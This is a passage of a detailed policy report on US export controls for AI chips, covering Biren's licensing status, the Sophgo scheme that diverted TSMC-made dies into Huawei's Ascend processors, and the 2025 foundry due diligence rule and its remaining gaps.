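1. Biren's 2,048 TOPS at 8 bits corresponds to 1,024 MacTOPS. TPP is 2 × 1,024 × 8 = 16,384, slightly more than an H100's.
2. The two dies cover about 1,074 square millimetres. Performance density is 16,384 ÷ 1,074, or about 15.3.
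3. The chip is more than three times over the 4,800 limit. It is also over both parts of the second condition.

SemiAnalysis warns that Biren may not count operations the way BIS does. If Biren counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, the true TPP would be twice as high, which would not change the result. The figures also assume a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, and a slower clock would lower the TPP in proportion.

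The density limit prevents a designer from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting one powerful processor into several chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, that the buyer could wire together. Suppose Biren had slowed the single-die BR104 until its TPP was 4,000. Its die measures about 537 square millimetres, so the density would be 7.4 and the chip would still need a licence. Biren would have to bring the TPP below about 3,180, less than 40% of the chip's full speed. The two limits allow the same TPP only when the die measures about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that a foundry's machines can print, so the density limit is the stricter one for almost any single-die data-centre chip.

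Some chips just below these limits fall under a second tier, 3A090.b. The 2023 rule let suppliers ship them to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days, but not to companies on the Entity List.

A chip above the limits can still get a licence, depending partly on its shipping route. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The BR100 would pass both tests. But the policy covers only exports from the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments straight from Taiwan. A seller can bring foreign-made chips into the United States first and pay a 25% duty, which is practical for Nvidia but not for a Chinese designer on the Entity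 List.

### Biren's listing

On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Biren and Moore Threads, another Chinese designer of AI chips, to its Entity List, along with their subsidiaries. It gave each entry a "footnote 4", which works much as footnote 1 does for Huawei (BIS, 2023). Foundries now needed a licence to send chips to these companies or to parties acting on their behalf (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). The requirement has no performance threshold, so Biren could no longer escape the controls by making its designs slower.

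The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* says Biren lost access to TSMC because it was added to the Entity List. But TSMC had suspended production for Biren a year earlier, and it isn't clear how much work, if any, had resumed in between.

Biren has since emphasised greater reliance on domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. In practice, this probably means using a Chinese foundry for its main processors. Investors don't seem to mind. Biren raised $717 million in its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, and its shares closed 76% above the offer price on the first day (Fortune, 2026).

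### Two things to hide

Until October 2022, an unlisted Chinese designer could order a very fast AI chip from TSMC without a licence. A front company working for Huawei could therefore describe the chip truthfully and had to lie only about the customer.

After that, a front company that described the chip truthfully would have been treated the same way as Biren. Understating the chip's performance alone is not enough for Huawei, because BIS restricts even its slow chips. A company on the Entity List that wants an AI processor from a foreign foundry must hide both its name and the chip's TPP.

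The name is probably the easier of the two to hide. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described TSMC's checks on end customers as weak and argued that firms can set up shell companies faster than regulators can update their lists. They were writing about shells that own chip factories in China, which cost much more to set up than a shell that only has to place orders.

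Performance is harder to disguise, because the foundry prints the die and knows its area. A customer that orders a 600-square-millimetre AI die at 7 nanometres and says it needs no licence is implying that the TPP is below about 3,550. That is very low for a die that size, and the foundry can ask why. Since 2023 BIS has also told foundries to be suspicious of a Chinese customer's chip that combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that ships bare wafers can easily miss this warning sign, because another company adds the memory later.

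A front company also has the advantage that its chip is unknown, whereas Biren had advertised the BR100 to investors and customers, and TSMC reacted to that public information. The front company still has to explain why it needs thousands of wafers of a large, modern die. An established design firm with its own products and order history can do that far more convincingly than a new shell company, and Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained its TSMC wafers through such firms.

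## Sophgo: how Huawei's dies came to be made at TSMC

The best documented of these firms is Sophgo, a real chip designer, so an order from it for a large AI die would not have looked strange. According to Asia Times, Micree Zhan founded it in April 2019 to design general-purpose processors and tensor processing units, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic. Two other design firms, Sophon and Cvitek, merged into it, and Zhao Hong'ai, who had founded both, became its chief executive. Sophgo said it had research centres in more than ten Chinese cities, as well as in the United States and Singapore.

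Zhan had also co-founded Bitmain, a Chinese company that makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Freifeld and Potkin, in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, call Sophgo a Bitmain affiliate. They found Zhan listed as co-founder of both companies in a corporate registration database, and found that Sophgo had used a Bitmain email address when it wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2023. Asia Times reported that Zhan held 22% of Sophgo and that a company controlled by its executives held another 33.1%, so Sophgo and Bitmain look more like sister companies than parent and subsidiary.

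In 2021 prosecutors in Taiwan raided Bitmain's operations there and accused two of its affiliates, IC Link and WiseCore, of illegally recruiting Taiwanese chip engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and were fined. In August 2024 Richard Hu Weixing of the University of Macau wrote that some mainland Chinese firms had used the same two affiliates to get access to TSMC's factories, according to Asia Times.

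Evidence of earlier ties between Zhan and Huawei is thin. TMTPost, a Chinese news site, reported that a Bitmain unit had worked with Huawei on bitcoin wallets for phones in 2018, and that Sophgo's first legal representative was a former Huawei employee, who left in 2021. TMTPost's article disappeared from the Chinese internet the day it was published. Another Chinese outlet reported in 2020 that Zhan wanted Bitmain to copy Huawei's management systems. These reports suggest that people at the companies knew each other, but not that Huawei controlled Sophgo.

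### The order and where the dies went

Two people told Freifeld and Potkin that Sophgo ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC made the chip on its 7-nanometre process. Sophgo then diverted the wafers to Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on China, which dates the scheme to 2023 and 2024.

Nobody has publicly explained how the dies got from TSMC to Huawei, and Reuters could not find out in October 2024. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that TSMC shipped them to China, which fits the industry account that covertly ordered dies go back there for packaging. But no contract, invoice or shipping record between Sophgo and Huawei is public, so the last part of the route is inferred from where the dies started and where they turned up.

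It seems unlikely that the two chips match because Sophgo designed the die itself and sold it to Huawei. The die closely resembles the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made for Huawei before the 2020 rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. Huawei's engineers also already knew TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so they did not need another company's layout. If Sophgo had sold Huawei a die of its own design, the sale would still have come under the Huawei rule, but it would not have been proxy fabrication.

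Huawei put the dies into two processors. The Ascend 910B contains one, and the newer 910C contains two in a single package. Huawei never formally launched the 910B, which appeared on the Chinese market in 2023 and quickly became the most popular alternative to Nvidia's products, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain*. Freifeld and Potkin instead date its release to 2022. If they are right, the first units came out before the Sophgo orders that the House committee describes, and SMIC probably made the dies in those units.

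### How many dies

Estimates of the quantity rose sharply within six months:

- In October 2024 Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC. They called this a low volume beside the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the 910B.
- In March 2025 CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Its sources were government officials, and CSIS added the words "if true".
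- In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and that they probably went to Huawei. The estimate appears in a Reuters story, Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).
- Eight days later Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, gave 2.9 million dies, from about $500 million of wafers.

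The three figures from 2025 are compatible, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. But they may not be fully independent. Heim and SemiAnalysis published nearly the same number at almost the same time and could have had the same information, and the House committee cites SemiAnalysis for its "millions". TSMC and BIS do not appear to have published a count.

Reuters' reporting gives SemiAnalysis's dollar figure some outside support. Its sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US penalties can be up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so that implies at least $500 million of sales. However, SemiAnalysis could have derived its figure from the same penalty. At 2.9 million dies, $500 million comes to about $170 each.

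The October 2024 estimate was clearly too low if the later counts are even roughly right. CSIS calculates that about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so two million dies would take 25,000 wafers even if every die worked, and 2.9 million would take more than 36,000. Those totals are of the same order of magnitude as the number of wafers SemiAnalysis had attributed to SMIC. SMIC's wafers also had fewer working dies, since a source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 on each were fully functional.

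SemiAnalysis reversed its view of who supplied Huawei. In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs contained TSMC dies. They added that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired samples of both chips, and that every one had a TSMC die. The samples weren't random, so SMIC may still have supplied a minority, but it would be odd if SMIC had been the main supplier and none of the samples contained its dies.

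There is another way to test the number. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of them fail in packaging. Treating all the other processors as single-die chips with no losses, two years of shipments would use about 2.4 million dies:

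1. 653,000 working 910Cs require about 871,000 attempts, or 1.74 million dies.
2. The other 152,000 processors in 2025 and the 507,000 in 2024 need about 660,000.

A stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied everything Huawei shipped, with some left over for 2026. With just over 2 million, Huawei would also have needed dies from SMIC. The shipment figures and the 2.9 million estimate come from the same firm, so their agreement shows only that the firm's numbers are consistent. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to exhaust this stock, which it calls a "die bank", by about June 2026.

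### The teardown of October 2024

TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, exposed the scheme when it examined an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, and found that the card's 910B die came from TSMC. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the maker of the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware.

A laboratory can identify the foundry because each manufacturing process leaves its own dimensions in the silicon. A teardown usually goes roughly like this:

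1. Technicians take the processor off its card and dissolve or grind away the packaging until the dies are bare. They can then examine the processor die separately from the memory.
2. They measure and photograph the die, including any marks that the designer or the foundry left in the metal.
3. They remove the layers of the circuit one at a time and photograph each. They also cut a very thin slice through the transistors and look at it under an electron microscope.
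4. They measure the smallest repeated features, such as the spacing between transistor gates, the spacing between the finest wires and the area of one memory cell. They compare these with chips whose maker they already know.

The customer decides what the circuit does, but the foundry's process largely fixes these dimensions. "7-nanometre" is a marketing name, and TSMC's and SMIC's processes differ by amounts that an electron microscope can measure. A year earlier, TechInsights had identified SMIC as the maker of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

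A teardown doesn't reveal who ordered the die, when the foundry made it or how many more there are. TSMC could answer those questions, because a foundry knows which customer each of its designs belongs to. Once TSMC knew what the die looked like, it could search its orders for the same pattern.

Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to 9 October 2024, but Asia Financial's *TSMC Ends Dealings With Firm Seen as Proxy Buyer For Huawei* described it as still unpublished two weeks later and said TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing. According to a Taiwanese official in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. At about the same time, TSMC alerted the US and Taiwanese governments, halted shipments to the customer and began an investigation.

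On 18 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. On 22 October SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) relayed news that TSMC had itself contacted the department. Sophgo's name became public four days later.

TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) repeats a slightly different account from the Financial Times, in which TSMC went to the Commerce Department after receiving an order for a chip similar to the 910B. This suggests that TSMC spotted the order by itself. The accounts are consistent if TSMC found the order by searching its records after TechInsights contacted it, and the dates make that more likely. The difference matters to TSMC because a company gets less moral credit for reporting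 something that an outsider is about to publish.

### What the companies said

Sophgo issued the broadest denial, saying it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had always complied with US export controls. It also said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove that it had nothing to do with the investigation. Bitmain called reports of its own involvement false and threatened to sue media outlets that spread them.

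Huawei issued a narrower denial, saying it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the 2020 rule. That could be literally true even if Huawei received the dies, because Sophgo was the customer on paper.

TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, that it had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative, and that it knew of no investigation into itself. The first claim can only be true if "supplied" means sold to Huawei directly or knowingly. By April 2025 TSMC said it was cooperating with the department. That year it also all but confirmed that it had made dies used by Huawei. According to Notebookcheck, it said that the die in the newer 910C was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and selling that die.

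It is therefore well established that TSMC made the dies and that Huawei used them. The claim that Sophgo placed the order rests on unnamed sources in news reports, although the US government's later treatment of Sophgo supports it. The claim that Sophgo knew it was working for Huawei remains an allegation. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for Sophgo to order a Huawei processor, but Sophgo has not had to answer the charge in a public proceeding. The die counts are the least certain.

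### Why it took so long

An outside laboratory needs a finished product to examine, and TSMC finished the wafers months before anyone could buy a processor that contained them. Huawei also kept the 910B's manufacturers secret and sold it mainly within China. Many observers assumed that the die came from SMIC, which had unexpectedly produced a 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023. Huawei is also thought to have stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 deadline, so a single TSMC die could have come from that stock. The match with a recent order ruled out that explanation.

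This makes teardowns a poor way to stop a proxy. By the time TechInsights reported, TSMC had probably made most or all of the 2.9 million dies. A teardown can end a scheme and help show who was responsible, but it can't get the dies back.

TSMC had evidence much earlier. Heim argues that it should not have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI and the chips might be diverted to a company like Huawei. Published figures support his claim about the design. Patel, Nishball and Xie put a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 780 trillion per processor and 390 trillion per die, which gives each die a total processing performance of about 6,250. CSIS gives the die's area as 666 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 9.4. The die exceeds both limits in force since late 2023,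 which are 4,800 for performance alone and 5.92 for density.

TSMC relied on Sophgo to tell it the chip's performance. To stay under the density limit, Sophgo would have had to claim a total processing performance below about 3,940, less than two-thirds of the true figure. Orders from early 2023 were easier for Sophgo, because it could still have claimed then that the chip's links were too slow for the controls to apply.

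TSMC had also made Huawei's earlier Ascend 910, and the new 910B die resembled it closely enough that it should have worried an engineer who compared the two. But engineers may have had no reason to compare them, since TSMC had stopped serving Huawei in 2020, foundries keep customers' designs confidential, and the 910B was not an exact copy. Automatically comparing new masks with those of barred customers seems technically feasible, but it would find only designs derived from chips that the same foundry had made.

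The size of the order was another clue. Half a billion dollars of wafers is a lot for a little-known design firm, and TSMC could have asked to see a Sophgo product with the die in it. But Sophgo had a fairly good cover story, because it already designed AI chips and its sister company was in a business that uses chips in enormous numbers.

### The Entity List and PowerAIR

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chip at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. The order also covered law-abiding Chinese designers, and Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, saw it as a possible shift from targeting companies to restricting access more comprehensively. MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* argues that Huawei's use of TSMC showed how badly it needed a better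 factory than SMIC's. That seems right, even though Arisa Liu, of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, complained that the controls were "porous". Huawei took the risk because the controls had cut it off from something valuable, and it succeeded because TSMC was not checking well enough.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two rules on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). One tightened the checks that foundries must make, and the other added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS separately listed more Chinese companies the same day, and South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) puts the total at 27, including Sophgo and others linked to it.

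BIS said that the 16 companies contributed to advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese police and security agencies and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted in WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). Citing a risk of diversion is weaker than claiming that Sophgo had passed 2.9 million dies to Huawei, but BIS did not need the stronger claim to list the companies.

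The listing bars Sophgo from TSMC and from most American goods, but the company is still in the chip business. By late 2025 SMIC had apparently agreed to give limited capacity to Chinese designers on the Entity List, including Sophgo, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in American Affairs. So Sophgo now competes with Huawei for space in the same Chinese factories.

TSMC meanwhile checked its other customers. In January 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after a review pointed to a potential breach of US export controls, according to three sources cited in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Pan, 2025). *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties* (Tom's Hardware) reports that TSMC could not identify the end user of the chips PowerAIR had ordered and presumed a possible link to Huawei.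 No teardown has publicly tied a PowerAIR chip to a Huawei product, so the link is only suspected.

The case is still embarrassing for TSMC. Silicon UK's *TSMC Cuts Off Singapore Company Amidst Huawei Fallout* reports that the newspaper that broke the story could find no website, telephone number or email address for PowerAIR. Sophgo had executives, signs of respectability and a plausible range of products, which helps explain how it passed a customer check, but it is much harder to see how PowerAIR did. TSMC seems to have found the problem within about three months once it looked, which suggests that it had not looked very hard before.

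### Later teardowns and new suspicions

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October it said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). The finding confirmed that Huawei was still using foreign parts a year after TSMC had cut off Sophgo.

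It did not show that TSMC was still supplying them. TSMC replied that this was the old die, not a newer or more advanced one, which is consistent with a stockpile. But dies of the same design look much the same whether they were made before or after October 2024, so the claim that production stopped then rests mainly on TSMC's word. A different TSMC die in a new Huawei product would be stronger evidence of a second scheme.

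According to *Innovation under Pressure*, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights, the laboratory that made the original discovery, on its Unreliable Entity List for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's designs through a third party. The list is China's counterpart to the American Entity List and lets the ministry restrict a foreign company's trade and investment in China. TechInsights can presumably still get Huawei products through intermediaries, but people in China now have more reason not to help it. The listing also does not fit well with the denials from Huawei and Sophgo, since it punishes a company for publishing something that both say did not happen.

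SemiAnalysis has suggested that Huawei found replacements for Sophgo. In April 2025 it reported a rumour, which it said it could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another firm. In September Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make the switch chips that connect its Ascend processors, and that TSMC had also made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 data-centre processor on the 5-nanometre process. They wrote of "ample evidence" that Huawei still uses shells, but no public teardown has confirmed this in the way that TechInsights confirmed that TSMC made the Ascend die.

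Such orders would be harder to catch and punish than Sophgo's, because ordinary processors and switch chips usually fall below the limits for AI chips. They would still help Huawei make AI processors, because each wafer of these chips made at TSMC would free capacity at SMIC for another wafer of Ascend dies.

Similar rumours circulated in China in late 2025, after reports that SMIC had begun volume production of a 5-nanometre-class process. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, some people in the industry suspected that third parties were really getting the chips from TSMC. The rumour was hard to test because, in early 2026, no clear teardown had shown a 5-nanometre part that SMIC had made at commercial scale. CSIS had warned that Huawei might also try Samsung's or Intel's factories. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman asked BIS to brief the committee by the end of that month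 on whether it had uncovered any further diversion. No later case like Sophgo's has been publicly confirmed.

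## The foundry due diligence rule of 2025

In January 2025, three months after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, BIS issued what is usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Under the rule, foundries must treat almost every modern logic chip as a restricted AI processor until they have good evidence that it isn't one, and they can no longer classify a chip on the customer's word alone.

### What was wrong with the earlier guidance

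Until then, foundries relied mostly on the designer's own figures for a chip's performance. The main check on those figures was the 2023 red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS conceded in the preamble to the new rule that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits, and that the red flag did not help foundries with such orders. It also described how a customer could exploit this gap by ordering a die just under the threshold and hiring a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits.

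Sophgo's order may have slipped through in much this way. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's 666-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion, too few to trigger the red flag even if TSMC had counted every one.

BIS therefore switched to facts that are harder to lie about. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work with the packaging company to determine how many transistors the finished chip contains.

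### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the silicon surface. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The presumed use matters because chips not intended for data centres are exempt up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A company that can't overcome the presumption must follow the same licence rules as for an H100. The presumption doesn't apply to companies further down the chain, such as phone shops.

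The order that TSMC received in November 2024 covered chips for China at 7 nanometres or below. The new rule applied to every foundry and reached back to 16 nanometres, and foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025. They can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
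- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the rule allows.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, mostly American, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. An approved designer's datasheet is still the customer's own claim, but BIS has reviewed that customer's ownership, its compliance record and how long it has been buying advanced chips.

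Nvidia's AI processors actually exceed the limits, so an accurate datasheet cannot clear them. TSMC can ship them under a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers deliveries to private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage. The 2025 rule closed that exception to chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

### Counting transistors

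A foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all such dies in the package. This usually overstates the true number, so for a borderline chip the foundry may instead run standard verification software on the design file. At the 91 million transistors per square millimetre usually quoted for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die of about 330 square millimetres reaches 30 billion transistors.

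The limit rises over time, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory:

| Year of shipment | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no figure given |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule is carelessly drafted in places. BIS presumably meant the 2027 figure to carry over into 2028, but under the literal text the limit drops back to 30 billion for that year. The last paragraph of the same note reverses a comparison, so that foundries must presume chips *below* 30 billion transistors are restricted, whereas the preamble has "exceeding". That wording may explain Tom's Hardware's report in November 2026 that even a chip with under 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory remains suspect.

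### Authorised designers and the questionnaire

Approval takes time, so BIS created the looser status of "authorised" designer. Until a cut-off date, a designer qualified without BIS vetting if it met three conditions. It had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. Neither it nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. It also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

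BIS first set 13 April 2026 as the cut-off for automatic authorised status. After that date, a designer would be authorised only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. The automatic status should therefore still be available in early December 2026.

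An applicant for approval must describe its owners, its links with governments and armed forces, and the chips it expects to design, and must agree to on-site checks by US officials. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Every quarter, foundries report to BIS on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they have made for authorised designers, including product names, model numbers and quantities. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. Each report includes a questionnaire with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, and any "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag. Some of the questions are very basic:

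- Does the company lack a website?
- Does its email address lack the company's domain name?
- Is the quantity out of proportion to the company's size?
- Is it paying more than the market price?
- Do its senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties?

PowerAIR, which had no website that reporters could find, would have failed the first question on the form. Sophgo, an established firm, would have done much better there but would have had trouble with the question about Chinese parent companies. A Chinese company can't be an authorised designer anyway.

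### A phone processor and an AI processor

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, unveiled a 3-nanometre phone processor of its own, the XRING O1, in May 2025. According to Xiaomi it has 19 billion transistors on a die of 109 square millimetres. TSMC is the reported manufacturer. Under the rule as it stood then:

1. The chip is far below 16 nanometres, so TSMC must presume that it is a restricted AI processor.
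2. Xiaomi's datasheet can't help, because Xiaomi is Chinese and so neither approved nor authorised.
3. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, or an approved company such as ASE does, the transistor count can decide the matter. At a little over 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a common estimate for the process, TSMC's rough method gives about 23 billion.
4. Both that figure and Xiaomi's are under 30 billion. TSMC can attest to this and ship the chip to China without a licence.

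The rule cost Xiaomi only the option of sending bare wafers to an unapproved packaging company in China.

In an order like Sophgo's, a Chinese design firm wants wafers of a 666-square-millimetre die at 7 nanometres, claims a TPP of 3,900 and plans to have the dies packaged in China. The presumption applies again, and TSMC may not rely on the claimed TPP. Since the wafers will leave Taiwan unpackaged, neither TSMC nor an approved packager can provide an attestation. TSMC therefore needs a licence to send them to China, and BIS reviews applications for one with a presumption of denial. If the firm offers to let TSMC package the dies, TSMC would get 61 billion transistors by its rough method, or perhaps 44 billion by counting from the design file, both well over the limit. TSMC would also see the high-bandwidth memory being added.

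The rule would have stopped the Sophgo scheme at the first shipment, even if no one at TSMC had recognised the design as Huawei's or doubted Sophgo's honesty.

According to National Law Review, BIS has barred designers that are located in China or have a Chinese parent from using either packaging route since 19 November 2026. Xiaomi's phone processor is therefore blocked too, despite its transistor count. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

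### What would still get through

A front company in an eligible country could still do what Sophgo did. Suppose Huawei's intermediary is a design firm in Osaka with Japanese shareholders. Japan is in the eligible groups, so until the end of 2026 the firm is authorised as soon as it agrees to the reporting. It can then overcome the presumption with its datasheet and send the wafers to any packaging company. TSMC would still have to take seriously red flags such as an implausibly low TPP for so large a die, but that was already true in 2023. The main difference is that BIS would receive a report with the firm's name and quantities within a few months, which would help it catch the scheme but not prevent it.

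From January 2027 the firm would have to apply for approval first, and would then be authorised for 180 days. If Sophgo ordered about 36,000 wafers over two years, the same pace would yield some 9,000 wafers in 180 days, or around 700,000 dies. Lying to BIS in an application would be riskier than lying to a foundry, and a foundry might hesitate to give a newcomer so much capacity. Even so, BIS might do better to authorise firms only after an initial check of their applications.

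Smaller AI dies are another gap. A version of Huawei's die cut down to 29 billion transistors would fall under the limit, which BIS considers very unlikely for an advanced AI chip. It would keep about two-thirds of the original's performance, for a TPP of around 4,100, and the same performance density of about 9.4, which is high enough for it to be restricted under 3A090.a. The foundry could truthfully attest to the transistor count even with high-bandwidth memory in the package. The attestation wouldn't make the shipment legal, because that depends on the chip's actual performance, but the foundry would again rely on the customer to report that performance. The November 2026 change closed this gap for openly Chinese designers and those in several other countries, but not for a front company elsewhere.

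The rule also does little about the switch chips and Kunpeng processors that SemiAnalysis suspects Huawei of getting from TSMC through shell companies. Such chips can fall below the AI limits even when the datasheet is accurate, and only the questionnaire covers who is behind the order.

### The link to the AI Diffusion Rule

The foundry rule governs how a foundry classifies a chip. Whether the shipment then needs a licence depends on § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR, which BIS had just rewritten in a different rule.

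The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released in the same week as the foundry rule, was the Biden administration's plan to require a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk trade. Before that, a chip under 3A090.a needed a licence if it was going to China or certain other countries, or to a company headquartered in an embargoed country. A foundry generally needed no licence to send wafers to an apparently independent customer in Taiwan or Singapore. The foundry rule's presumption affected those deliveries only because the AI Diffusion Rule had made the licence requirement worldwide.

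On 13 May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide controls and planned to rescind them. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that BIS would keep licence requirements for most Gulf states and lift them for countries such as India and Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes BIS as discarding the old controls before it had a replacement ready.

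A foundry could now argue that it could ship wafers for an unvetted designer in Singapore without a licence because, although the dies still counted as restricted AI chips, BIS no longer enforced the licence requirement for Singapore. No foundry is known to have acted on this argument. Moolenaar, of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

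### The guidance of May 2026

The announcement also led exporters to ask whether the older licence requirement for Chinese companies' branches abroad had lapsed. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the paragraph on worldwide licence requirements, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the requirement had applied all along, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the policy of non-enforcement covered only companies with no headquarters or parent in China or another embargoed country. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement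 of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers products containing the chips.

Reuters' *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* reports two complaints about gaps in the guidance. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS in June to address Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries that order custom chips from TSMC. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the guidance did not address front companies that place such orders for Chinese firms.

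McGuire's objection seems stronger. The licence requirement that BIS had just confirmed applies to restricted chips from foundries as well as from Nvidia, so it already covered an openly Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia, and the foundry still had to presume that the chip was restricted. A front company with no visible Chinese owner looked to the foundry like the kind of customer for which BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement. The order was still illegal because the real customer was Chinese, but the foundry had little legal reason to find that out.

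### Moolenaar's letter and the November rule

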